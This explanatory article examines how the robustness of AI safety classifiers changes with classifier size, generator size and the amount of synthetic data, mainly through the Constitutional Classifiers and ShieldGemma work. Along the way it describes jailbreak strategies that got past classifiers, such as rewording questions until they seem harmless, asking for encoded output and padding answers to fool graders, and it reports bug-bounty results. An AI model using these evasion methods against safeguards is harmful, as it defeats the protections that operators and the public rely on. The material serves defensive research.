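# How the robustness of AI safety classifiers changes with classifier size, generator size and the amount of synthetic training data

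## How safety classifiers are trained and how their robustness is measured

A safety classifier, or guard model, judges whether the messages between a user and an AI system are harmful. If it finds harmful content, the system blocks the message or cuts the answer short. The AI system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, and most current safety classifiers are language models too. They range in size from tens of millions to tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

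Real examples of dangerous conversations are scarce, so many developers train their classifiers on synthetic data, which is written by another language model. A developer can spend money on a larger classifier, a larger model to write the examples (the generator), or more examples. Developers have to test whether any of these makes the classifier more robust, meaning harder to fool, and the answer depends a good deal on how they measure robustness.

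### Where the classifiers sit

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the main model is still writing it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes an output classifier that runs after every sentence and stops the answer once the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. Each check takes about 68 milliseconds, compared with roughly ten seconds for a rival guard that writes out its reasoning first. Speed is one reason developers do not just use the largest classifier they can train.

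Input and output classifiers can each catch attacks that the other misses. If a disguised request gets past the input classifier, the output classifier can still flag a plainly harmful answer. An attacker may try to evade the output classifier by asking for an encoded answer, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.

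Developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but this training often fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give content it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of work by Sharma and colleagues, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. With input and output classifiers added, the system refused over 95%. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

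A separate classifier is also easier to update, since a developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Training the main model to resist particular attacks may not protect it against others. In early experiments by Sharma and colleagues, fine-tuning on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for instance from text to code.

### The training pipeline

Training starts with a written policy. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early input-output safeguard from Meta, used a taxonomy of risks with a policy attached. Sharma and colleagues call their policy a constitution, and it covers both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list is meant to limit false alarms on legitimate questions.

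A generator then writes examples for each category. Because ordinary chatbots refuse to write harmful text, Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one without harmlessness training, to write queries and then harmful and harmless answers to them. They used a prompted language model to filter out any remaining refusals. They also gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks. A larger generator could plausibly write more varied and more accurate text, but that would not necessarily make the text better training data. In the team's experience, low-quality attack examples may make a classifier worse.

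The labeller, which decides which examples count as harmful, can be a person or a model and need not be the generator. Where a generator follows a constitution, the label can come with the instruction, so text written for the category "purifying restricted chemicals" is labelled harmful. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) instead used Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard with 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts that it had not written, taken from 24 public datasets. The guard made recognisable mistakes, such as marking as safe some prompts from two collections that contain only harmful requests, and the team overrode those labels before training. The 1-billion-parameter version would have been a worse labeller, since it largely failed to assign the self-harm and sensitive-information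 labels.

Labeller size is therefore a separate variable from generator size. If the same model writes and labels the examples, and replacing it with a larger one improves the classifier, an experimenter can't tell whether the improvement came from the examples or the labels.

The next step, augmentation, creates more examples by translating existing ones, paraphrasing them, wrapping them in a known jailbreak, or applying several of these transformations in sequence. This makes "data volume" ambiguous. A set of 100,000 examples might hold 100,000 separate requests, or 5,000 requests in twenty versions each, and a classifier may well benefit more from one kind of growth than from the other. Developers usually also add harmless text from other sources, which changes the balance of harmful and harmless examples as well as the size of the set.

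Fine-tuning then continues the training of an existing language model on the labelled examples. Classifier size is the size of that model. The developer wants a score out of it rather than an essay, and there are at least two ways to get one. In the Llama Guard design, which *TWGuard* (2026) adapts to a local language setting, the model's first token (a word or piece of a word) is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the token's probability serves as the score. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues has a small extra layer that gives a score at every token. For a text of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 if the full text is harmful), they minimised

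$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalises confident wrong predictions. The sum applies it at every position, so the classifier must predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, which the team kept with weight $\lambda$ to regularise the fine-tuning.

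The last step is choosing a threshold. The system blocks anything that scores above it, so a lower threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent requests. Sharma and colleagues searched over pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within set limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, the limit was 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded system's rate. On single-turn prompts it was 5%, and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, it was 5 points above the unguarded system's rate.

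### The metrics

Every test of a classifier comes down to four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. The usual metrics follow:

$$\text{TPR} = \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

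$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items flagged. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, is often the main score reported for guard models. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, treats F1 as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements.

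AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does away with the single threshold. One moves the threshold through its whole range, plots precision $P$ against recall $R$, and takes the area:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$$

Computing AUPRC requires a score for every item. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 guard models, leaves it out because several commercial moderation services return only a verdict, without a score. AUROC is a similar metric, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

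Attack success rate (ASR) describes the whole guarded system rather than the classifier alone:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacks that obtain harmful content}}{\text{attacks attempted}}$$

The main model's own refusals lower the attack success rate (ASR), as does a strict definition of "harmful content". ASR also depends heavily on the pool of attacks. In Sharma and colleagues' work, safety-trained models without classifiers had an ASR of about 14% on a sample of prompts from human attackers and 86% on the synthetic set. The team had removed synthetic prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model. The human attackers had often reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, probably so much that the answers no longer contained much harmful detail; even the helpful-only model had an ASR of only about 16% on their prompts. Success rates can be compared only when the attacks and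 the grading are the same.

Error rates also depend on what counts as one "item", because each additional check within an item is another chance for a false alarm. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guard for AI agents, counts a whole sequence of actions as flagged if any step triggers the guard. When Na ran the sentence-by-sentence guard at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

### Two classifiers with the same F1

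On a hypothetical test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, classifier A catches 900 of the harmful items and wrongly flags 100 of the harmless ones. Classifier B catches 820 and wrongly flags 2.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught (TP) | 900 | 820 |
| Harmless items flagged (FP) | 100 | 2 |
| TPR (recall) | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| FPR | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 90.0% | 99.8% |
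| F1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

A and B have about the same F1 score but would perform very differently in use. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. A would catch 900 of them and block 99,900 legitimate requests, while B would catch 820 and block 1,998 legitimate ones. A's precision falls from 90% on the test set to under 1% here because precision, and therefore F1, depends on the proportion of harmful items, which is much higher in test sets than in real traffic.

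This does not prove that B is the better classifier. A's developer could raise its threshold until it also flagged only 0.2% of harmless items. Its TPR might then be 85% or 20%, and there is no way to tell which from the F1 scores. Robustness is therefore best stated as TPR on jailbreak attempts at a fixed FPR that is low enough for real use. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed systems often require an FPR below 1%.

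Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and compared its verdicts with and without writing out its reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall when few false positives were allowed. At the default threshold, the reasoning version had a recall of 76.9%, averaged over the benchmarks, and a false positive rate (FPR) of 15.3%. When they tightened the threshold to an FPR of 1%, its recall dropped to 13.8%, against 40.0% without reasoning. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, so false alarms scored as high as correct detections and no threshold could separate them. Na found the same pattern in another reasoning classifier. Its F1 (76.6) almost equalled that of the faster classifier (77.3), but 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at an FPR of 1%.

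Even "5% FPR" needs a footnote about whose prompts count as harmless. The standard procedure takes a set $C$ of harmless prompts and a budget $\alpha$, and sets the threshold at the score that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceeds:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where $s(x)$ is the score of prompt $x$ and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ the corresponding quantile. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, did this for detectors that read the internal activations of the guarded model. They set the threshold for 5% on 200 curated instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, a detector called MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it guarded. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR back to about 5%, but average detection across twelve families of attack, with Llama-2 as the guarded model, fell from 96.5% to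 57.0%. The detector was the same throughout.

AUROC did not reflect this problem. With Llama-3 as the guarded model, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of attacks but caught 0.2% of them at the threshold set on real users' prompts.

### Four kinds of test

Ordinary test items are undisguised requests and answers, like most items in public moderation benchmarks. They measure accuracy, but a good score on them is weak evidence that a classifier resists jailbreaks. Some test sets also contain only harmful items, so they cannot measure false alarms. To measure them, da Cruz Filho and colleagues had to set aside 600 harmless prompts.

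A fixed set of jailbreaks is a collection of known attacks, usually published. It is easy to run and repeat, but the classifier's developers may have trained on it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, had an accuracy of 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. With so few new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far smaller than the 57-point gap. Training on the public prompts may explain part of the gap, but the new prompts also used different tactics, such as posing as academic research or corporate business, and may simply have been harder. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme example, a detector with an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public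 data and 0.000 on an unseen set.

Held-out attacks are kinds of attack that the developer deliberately excluded from training. This is stricter than removing duplicates, since a new prompt can still use a technique that appeared in training. Sharma and colleagues built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts using techniques and text transformations absent from their augmentation step. The set was less novel for the output classifier than for the input classifier, because the output classifier reads answers, and an unfamiliar prompt can produce an answer similar to those seen in training.

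Adaptive attacks are the hardest test, because the attacker works against the particular classifier, sees what gets through and tries again. Tehabsim and colleagues explicitly excluded them, so even the low detection rates above come from attackers who were not trying to beat the detector. The result of an adaptive test depends on how much effort the attackers make. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a system guarded by its classifiers. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. By the end, after some 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four had done so, and one of them had a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions.

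### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

To measure the effect of classifier size, an experimenter has to change only the size. Every classifier must be trained on the same examples, with the same labels and augmentation. The base models should come from one family, because models from different families differ in architecture and pretraining data. An 8-billion-parameter model from one company may outperform a 2-billion-parameter model from another for reasons unrelated to size.

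Training settings can matter more than the quantity under study. da Cruz Filho and colleagues varied one part of the training recipe at a time for a classifier with about 4 million parameters. Removing a weighting that compensated for rare categories of harm lowered the average F1 across categories by 0.171, while adding about 22,000 examples to the original 75,000 raised it by 0.005. The second result comes from a single training run, and the added examples came from different sources, so it doesn't establish how much data volume matters. But an experimenter who changed the weighting and the volume together could have mistaken the effect of the weighting for an effect of volume.

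A fair comparison also uses the same rule to set every classifier's threshold. It sets each threshold separately to reach the same FPR on the same harmless prompts, and then compares TPR. Using the same threshold for every classifier can produce very different FPRs. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues applied 0.5 throughout, the FPR on their harmless prompts ranged from 3.8% for one classifier to 25.2% for another. Updating the underlying model can also change the FPR. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a guard as damaged if its false positives at least double, or fall by at least half, at an unchanged threshold.

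Experiments on generator size and data volume also need to hold the other factors fixed. To test generator size, the experimenter keeps the instructions, the labeller, the number of examples left after filtering and the classifier the same. To test data volume, the experimenter trains the same classifier on different-sized subsets of a single pool, and reports whether the larger subsets contain new requests or only new versions of old ones. Rankings of released guard models usually meet none of these conditions. The ten models that Young tested came from seven organisations, each with its own data, base model and policy, so their ranking is very weak evidence about the effect of size.

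## Constitutional Classifiers: five classifier sizes and varying amounts of data

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues published three scaling experiments on classifiers from the training pipeline described above. They trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, then trained classifiers of a single size on different amounts of data, and finally varied the number of transformations (such as translations, rewordings and jailbreak templates) that they applied to the training examples. Scaling up generally made the classifiers more robust in each experiment, but the size of the improvement is harder to determine because the team published the results as curves, without a table of values.

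### Ten questions in thousands of disguises

All the test attacks were based on ten questions about chemical weapons. The team disguised the questions by combining jailbreak techniques from the literature, techniques that had worked in their own testing, and changes to the text such as translation. Some of the 5,681 held-out attempts used entirely new jailbreaks, and the team had designed others specifically to get past classifiers. The team plotted each result twice, once for all attempts and once for the held-out ones.

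The test therefore presents very few underlying requests in many different forms. A high score is good evidence that a classifier can recognise one dangerous subject in an unfamiliar form, but no evidence about how it handles fraud, self-harm or the other categories that a general-purpose guard covers. The constitution in these experiments lists planning a bank robbery as permitted content, so that the classifiers would learn to flag only chemical weapons.

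The score is the TPR under the limits on false positives described earlier, one for each of three harmless test sets. For a single classifier $c$ with threshold $\tau$, a rule of this kind amounts to

$$R(c) = \max_{\tau}\ \text{TPR}_c(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}_{c,k}(\tau) \le \alpha_k \ \text{ for every harmless set } k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the limit for harmless set $k$. Lowering the threshold raises the TPR and every FPR together, so the best threshold is the lowest one that stays within all the limits. Whichever harmless set gives the classifier most trouble will decide where that is.

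A classifier can therefore improve its robustness score without getting better at recognising attacks. If it gives harmless text lower scores, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more jailbreaks. This probably explains several of the results below.

### Five sizes

For the size experiment, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned five models from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, labelled XS, S, M, L and XL. They used the same training settings and amount of data for each, and left out examples longer than 100,000 tokens. Robustness increased consistently with size.

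Larger input classifiers also had a smaller generalisation gap, meaning their TPR fell less between the full set of attempts and the held-out ones. This may be the more useful of the two findings, because attackers keep inventing new disguises and a developer can't train on them all in advance.

The plotted gap may well understate the real one. The team describes the held-out attempts as a subset of the whole test set. If the whole set is the 10,000 synthetic attempts used elsewhere in the work, 57% of it is held out, and the score for "all attempts" already includes most of the loss. Writing $s$ for the TPR on familiar attacks and $h$ for the TPR on held-out ones,

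$$\text{plotted gap} = (0.43\,s + 0.57\,h) - h = 0.43\,(s - h)$$

A classifier that did 20 points worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones would then show a gap of less than 9 points.

Anthropic has not published the parameter counts of the five models, but there is some information about their relative sizes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, worked with the same five models and gave the approximate cost of running each one as a share of the largest:

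| Model | Computation relative to XL |
|---|---|
| XS | 0.6% |
| S | 2% |
| M | 9% |
| L | 25% |
| XL | 100% |

Constitutional Classifiers treats these shares as roughly equal to shares of the parameter count, which would give XL about 170 times as many parameters as XS. For illustration, if XL had 100 billion parameters, XS would have about 600 million. The trend holds over a wide range, but nobody outside Anthropic can use it to predict the effect of moving from, say, 2 billion parameters to 8 billion.

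Classifier size is also confounded with the amount of pretraining data. Cunningham and colleagues report that each of the smaller models was pretrained on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters. XL was therefore pretrained on roughly 170 times as much text as XS, although all five models were fine-tuned on the same data. Cunningham and colleagues expect that small models would do better with much more pretraining, which developers normally give small models intended for cheap, heavy use. The curve therefore probably makes small classifiers look somewhat worse than they need to be.

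Using the same training settings for every classifier size could also have biased the comparison, because the best learning rate often depends on model size. Settings that suited the larger models would have exaggerated the trend, and settings that suited the smaller models would have hidden part of it.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a second comparison, on biological weapons. They trained the five models on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on about 4,000 disguised questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system. Their metric averages the TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives weight to the low FPRs that matter in real use. They averaged the results for the trained models over three random orderings of the training data. The much smaller models again did far worse than classifiers built on the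 largest one.

One result suggests why size helps. An XL model with only its last layer fine-tuned as a classifier performed about as well on the test attacks as a fully fine-tuned L model, and came quite close to a fully fine-tuned XL. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement. On data like its training data, however, the one-layer classifier had a much higher loss than fully trained models with similar test results, so it did comparatively well only on unfamiliar examples.

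The advantage of large classifiers seems to come from what the model learned in pretraining rather than from having more parameters to adjust during fine-tuning, because a large classifier with only one adjustable layer kept nearly all of the advantage. This explanation also fits the smaller generalisation gap that Sharma and colleagues found. However, Cunningham and colleagues did not let anyone attack these particular classifiers, and they warn that the ranking might change under direct attack.

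### Amount of data and number of transformations

For the data experiment, Sharma and colleagues switched to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line. They fine-tuned it on subsets of the training data, ranging from 1/64 of the tokens to all of them. They report that larger subsets substantially improved robustness.

"Constitutional Classifiers" does not give the size of the full training set. The 70,000 prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used came from an early version of it, which gives only a rough idea of the scale. A developer can conclude that a set 64 times smaller than Anthropic's was too small for this task, but can't tell from the curve whether 10,000 examples would be enough, or a million.

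Counting tokens also leaves open which kind of growth helped: more separate requests, more disguised versions of each request, or more harmless text.

The transformation experiment comes closer to separating the effect of data variety from that of data quantity. It held the training data at a quarter of the full number of tokens and changed only how many kinds of transformation were used: 1, 4, 12, 30 or 66 for input classifiers, and 0, 1, 3 or 11 for output classifiers. With the total fixed, adding kinds of transformation meant fewer examples of each. Robustness still generally increased, so more varied transformations seem to help even without more data.

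Sharma and colleagues describe this result more cautiously than the one for size, where they called the increase "consistent". Some of the test transformations also appear in training, and training on all 66 covers more of them than training on a smaller set, so the held-out curve is the better guide.

The team didn't vary classifier size and data volume together, and the two experiments used different series of models. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a small classifier trained on plenty of data would match a large one trained on little, though a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between them. The experiments also provide no evidence on generator size. Claude 3.5 models wrote the 70,000 prompts in Cunningham and colleagues' version of the data, and neither team tried a smaller or larger model in that role.

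Anthropic has since acted on both of the trends that it did measure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company deployed classifiers of this type with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at first only against biological weapons. By then the company had already started moving its classifiers to more capable models and expanding the synthetic training data.

### Why output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks

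The output classifiers did better on the held-out set than on the full set, even though classifiers normally do worse on unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations.

One explanation is that the set was held out only for the input classifier. The output classifier never receives the unfamiliar prompts, so there was no particular reason to expect a drop.

The other explanation is that the held-out set contained more jailbreaks that made the guarded model less capable, which the team noticed in preliminary experiments. These jailbreaks led the model to produce less reasonable-looking text, and the team suspects that the output classifier catches such text more easily because it looks odd. They did not test this separately. If they are right, part of the high score comes from attacks that would have been less useful to an attacker.

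In either case, the held-out curve for output classifiers does not measure how well they generalise, so the evidence that larger classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks better comes only from the input classifiers.

The two types also differ in how they give a verdict. The input classifier produces a word, as the language model was originally trained to do, while the output classifier uses its extra scoring layer. Sharma and colleagues tried both designs on both classifiers, and the word-based design was more robust in each case, by a larger margin for the input classifier. They accepted the weaker design for the output classifier because it simplified checking an answer while the model was still writing it. A gap between the input and output curves at a given size therefore reflects differences in both design and what the classifiers read.

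The automated tests mostly scored output classifiers on complete answers, but a deployed classifier has to stop an answer before the harmful part reaches the user. The team tested how well its final Haiku-based system did this on 10,000 attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the team cut off each answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it, 117 of the shortened answers (1.17% of all attacks) already contained enough detail to count as harmful. The team ran this test on only one system, so it is unknown whether larger classifiers stop harmful answers sooner.

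### False alarms on difficult chemistry

A classifier that rarely flags ordinary conversation can still flag many legitimate chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues tested the Haiku-based classifiers on the chemistry questions in two benchmarks. The FPR was 1.50% on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and 26.05% on GPQA, which contains much harder questions written by specialists.

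In a sample of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations with real users from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On general Claude.ai traffic, the classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The limits used to set the threshold apply to averages over all kinds of conversation, and expert chemistry is too rare in everyday use to affect those averages much.

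Sharma and colleagues also reversed the main experiment by holding robustness constant and comparing the FPR of the five classifier sizes on MMLU and GPQA chemistry. Larger classifiers generally had a lower FPR. The team concludes that the high FPR on GPQA comes mostly from small models' limited ability to understand difficult chemistry, and that larger classifiers can reduce it.

This seems plausible, and it may also explain part of the main size trend. A model that understands chemistry better gives lower scores to harmless chemistry questions, so its threshold can be lower, and it catches more attacks for the same number of false alarms. But the team held robustness at only 20% for this comparison. If that means a TPR of 20%, as it probably does, the threshold was far higher than anyone would use in practice, and only the most suspicious-looking questions would have scored above it. The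 benefit of size at a TPR of 90% could be larger or smaller.

### What the training data contains

Some of the largest effects in the work come from the content of the data. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the synthetic examples written from the harmless half of the constitution. Both versions also had the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the synthetic harmless examples raised robustness by over 40%. (The team doesn't specify whether these are percentage points.)

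Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks. Without them, detailed technical chemistry appears mostly in examples marked as harmful, and the classifier can learn to treat any chemistry as a warning sign. It then gives high scores to innocent questions, so the threshold has to be raised to stay within the limits on false positives, and many real attacks score below it. The team gives much the same explanation. Removing the harmless examples presumably also made the training set smaller, which could account for part of the loss of robustness, although more harmful examples could hardly have taught the classifier to recognize harmless questions.

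The team then removed one group of permitted topics at a time. The groups were harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful non-chemistry text, such as text about hacking, which these classifiers are supposed to ignore. Removing any of them reduced robustness, especially for the output classifier. No single group mattered most for both classifiers.

The axis for the size curves runs from 30% to 100%, so if all the plotted points lie within it, the 170-fold increase in classifier size added at most 70 percentage points. One decision about the content of the data had an effect of over 40%, which is comparable to the effect of a very large increase in size.

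The starting model also affected robustness. Constitutional Classifiers compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings. The base version, which had only been through pretraining, made a more robust classifier than a version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, or one with further training to be purely helpful. This is probably because chatbot training already teaches a model to treat certain content as harmful, and fine-tuning has to undo this where it conflicts with the constitution. For example, a chatbot may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons. For input classifiers, the paper's plot covers only the range from 90% to 100%, so the difference was less than 10 points. Comparing a small classifier built on a base model with a larger one built on a chatbot would mix this effect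 with the effect of size.

More data can also make a classifier worse. The team used a language model to write new jailbreaks for training, but many of them drew out harmful text that did not answer the original question. Training on these lowered performance in the automated tests, because they were not effective jailbreaks and only added noise. Training on every attack that counted as a success also produced classifiers that flagged too many harmless prompts. The team solved this by keeping only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer to the same question, and by adding about as many harmless questions on the same dangerous topics, for example whether international law bans chemical weapons.

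The filtered attacks and matching harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples in the systems that used them. The team found that these examples improved the classifiers in a prototype whose constitution covered several types of weapon. They left them out of the classifiers trained under the chemical-weapons constitution because early experiments showed that the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier. Sharma and colleagues did not confirm all of their practical advice in controlled experiments, and this caveat applies more to the warning about poor attack data than to the comparisons of starting models or harmless examples.

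### A smaller classifier that matched a larger one

Before running these tests, Sharma and colleagues had built a prototype with both classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it through a bug-bounty programme, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had two months and ten forbidden questions, and were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

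The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports obtained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine did so for more than six questions. One report seemed to have succeeded completely, but the team then found a software fault that had let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Most of the best results came from rewording questions until they seemed harmless, or from obtaining very long answers that happened to match many items on the grader's list. The team thinks many of these answers were much less useful than their grades suggest.

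The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for any commercial product. The team then trained a second version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to cover the same group of weapons. In a test on a random tenth of the attackers' prompts, 0.5% succeeded against the prototype's two classifiers and a smaller share succeeded against the Haiku-based ones. The Haiku-based classifiers had an FPR of about 1.74% on real traffic. The scaling tests used classifiers from a third system, which covered only chemical weapons.

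| | Prototype | Second version | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same | Chemical weapons |
| Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | FPR of about 1.74% | Refusals up by 0.38 points |
| Tested on | Live attacks by people | Prompts written against the prototype | Synthetic attacks |

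The size experiment changed only the size of the model, but the team changed much more between these two systems. The newer method had a much larger harmless constitution, more training data, more transformations, better training settings and recalibrated thresholds. The separate experiments suggest that the first three of these raise robustness at a given FPR. They could easily have outweighed the loss from using a smaller model, so the smaller classifier matching the larger one does not necessarily contradict the size trend.

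The comparison also favours the newer, Haiku-based system because the attackers wrote their prompts to beat the prototype and adjusted them according to what it let through. They never tried to beat the newer system, whose weak points may be elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore not be fully representative.

The missing test is a Sonnet-sized classifier trained with the newer method. The size trend predicts that it would do better than the Haiku-sized one, with the same limits on false alarms. A developer might still choose the smaller one because of the cost. To estimate the cost of the chemical-weapons classifiers, the team looked at 1,000 real exchanges, which had on average $N \approx 19{,}323$ input tokens and $M \approx 607$ output tokens. The input classifier reads the $N$ tokens and writes one token as its verdict, while the output classifier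 reads the $M$ tokens and writes nothing. With $p$ for the price per token,

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{p^{\text{classifier}}_{\text{in}}\,(N + M) + p^{\text{classifier}}_{\text{out}}}{p^{\text{guarded}}_{\text{in}}\,N + p^{\text{guarded}}_{\text{out}}\,M}$$

With Haiku guarding Sonnet, this came to the 23.7% mentioned earlier. Input tokens make up 97% of what the classifiers read, so the cost depends almost entirely on the size of the input classifier. If the input classifier were as large as the guarded model, the safeguard would cost almost as much to run as the model itself. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the input classifier is also the one whose generalisation gap shrank with a larger model.

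Constitutional Classifiers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier without fine-tuning, using instructions alone, instructions with written reasoning, or instructions with 32 examples. The smaller, fine-tuned Haiku classifiers were more robust than all three versions, added fewer refusals on real traffic and cost less. Adding more examples to the prompt generally helped Sonnet but made the prompt longer.

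The scores for the five classifiers in the size experiment come from a fixed collection of attacks, and nobody outside the team attacked them. A larger classifier might catch more of that collection and still have a flaw that a determined attacker would find within a few days. The human tests can't show whether larger classifiers resist human attackers better, because they covered complete systems that differed in many ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests in which people attacked an input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku together with a smaller output classifier, and found four jailbreaks that worked on every question. That system guarded a newer model than the prototype did, was tested on a different set of questions and had far stricter limits on false alarms, so its failures can't be attributed to the size of its classifiers.

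## ShieldGemma: the same training data at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters

Anthropic's larger classifiers are more robust, but the company has not published their sizes. Google has published the parameter counts of its ShieldGemma safety classifiers, released in July 2024. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*ShieldGemma*, 2024) made them by fine-tuning the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of downloadable language models. They used the same examples and training settings for all three.

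The larger ShieldGemma classifiers scored hardly better than the smallest. This is nearly a controlled comparison of size, though the three base models may also differ in their pretraining. The models are now more than two years old.

### From 134,000 examples to 10,500

The team first had a language model, usually Google's Gemini, list harmful topics and ordinary uses for a chatbot, such as writing emails or tweets. A model then combined these into prompts. For instance, it turned the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype" and the use "report" into a request for a report on how hot-headed head chefs are. Another model wrote answers. This produced 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-answer pairs, all in English and aimed at four kinds of harm: hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit material.

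To expand this set, a "critic" model read batches of examples and suggested improvements, and a generator wrote new examples that followed the suggestions. Half of the 20,000 new examples were meant to add variety and the other half to be harder. The team also added 14,000 examples from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations between people and chatbots.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Raw synthetic examples | 100,000 |
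| Expanded examples | 20,000 |
| Examples from HH-RLHF | 14,000 |
| Whole pool | 134,000 |
| Kept for labelling | 15,000 |
| Used for training | 10,500 |
| Used for testing | 4,500 |

Three human raters judged each of the 15,000 selected examples, and the majority decided the label. If Gemini was told to write hate speech but produced something mild, the raters could label it harmless. In Anthropic's pipeline, the generator's instructions could determine the label.

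After labelling, the team made extra training examples by swapping identity terms, such as one nationality for another, and keeping the original label. People then removed the bad ones. The remaining copies brought the final training set above 10,500 examples, but the team has not published how many there were.

### How cluster-margin selection works

The cut from 134,000 to 15,000 examples used active learning, which means choosing the examples most worth labelling. It used a method called cluster-margin, which selects examples that differ from one another and whose classification is uncertain.

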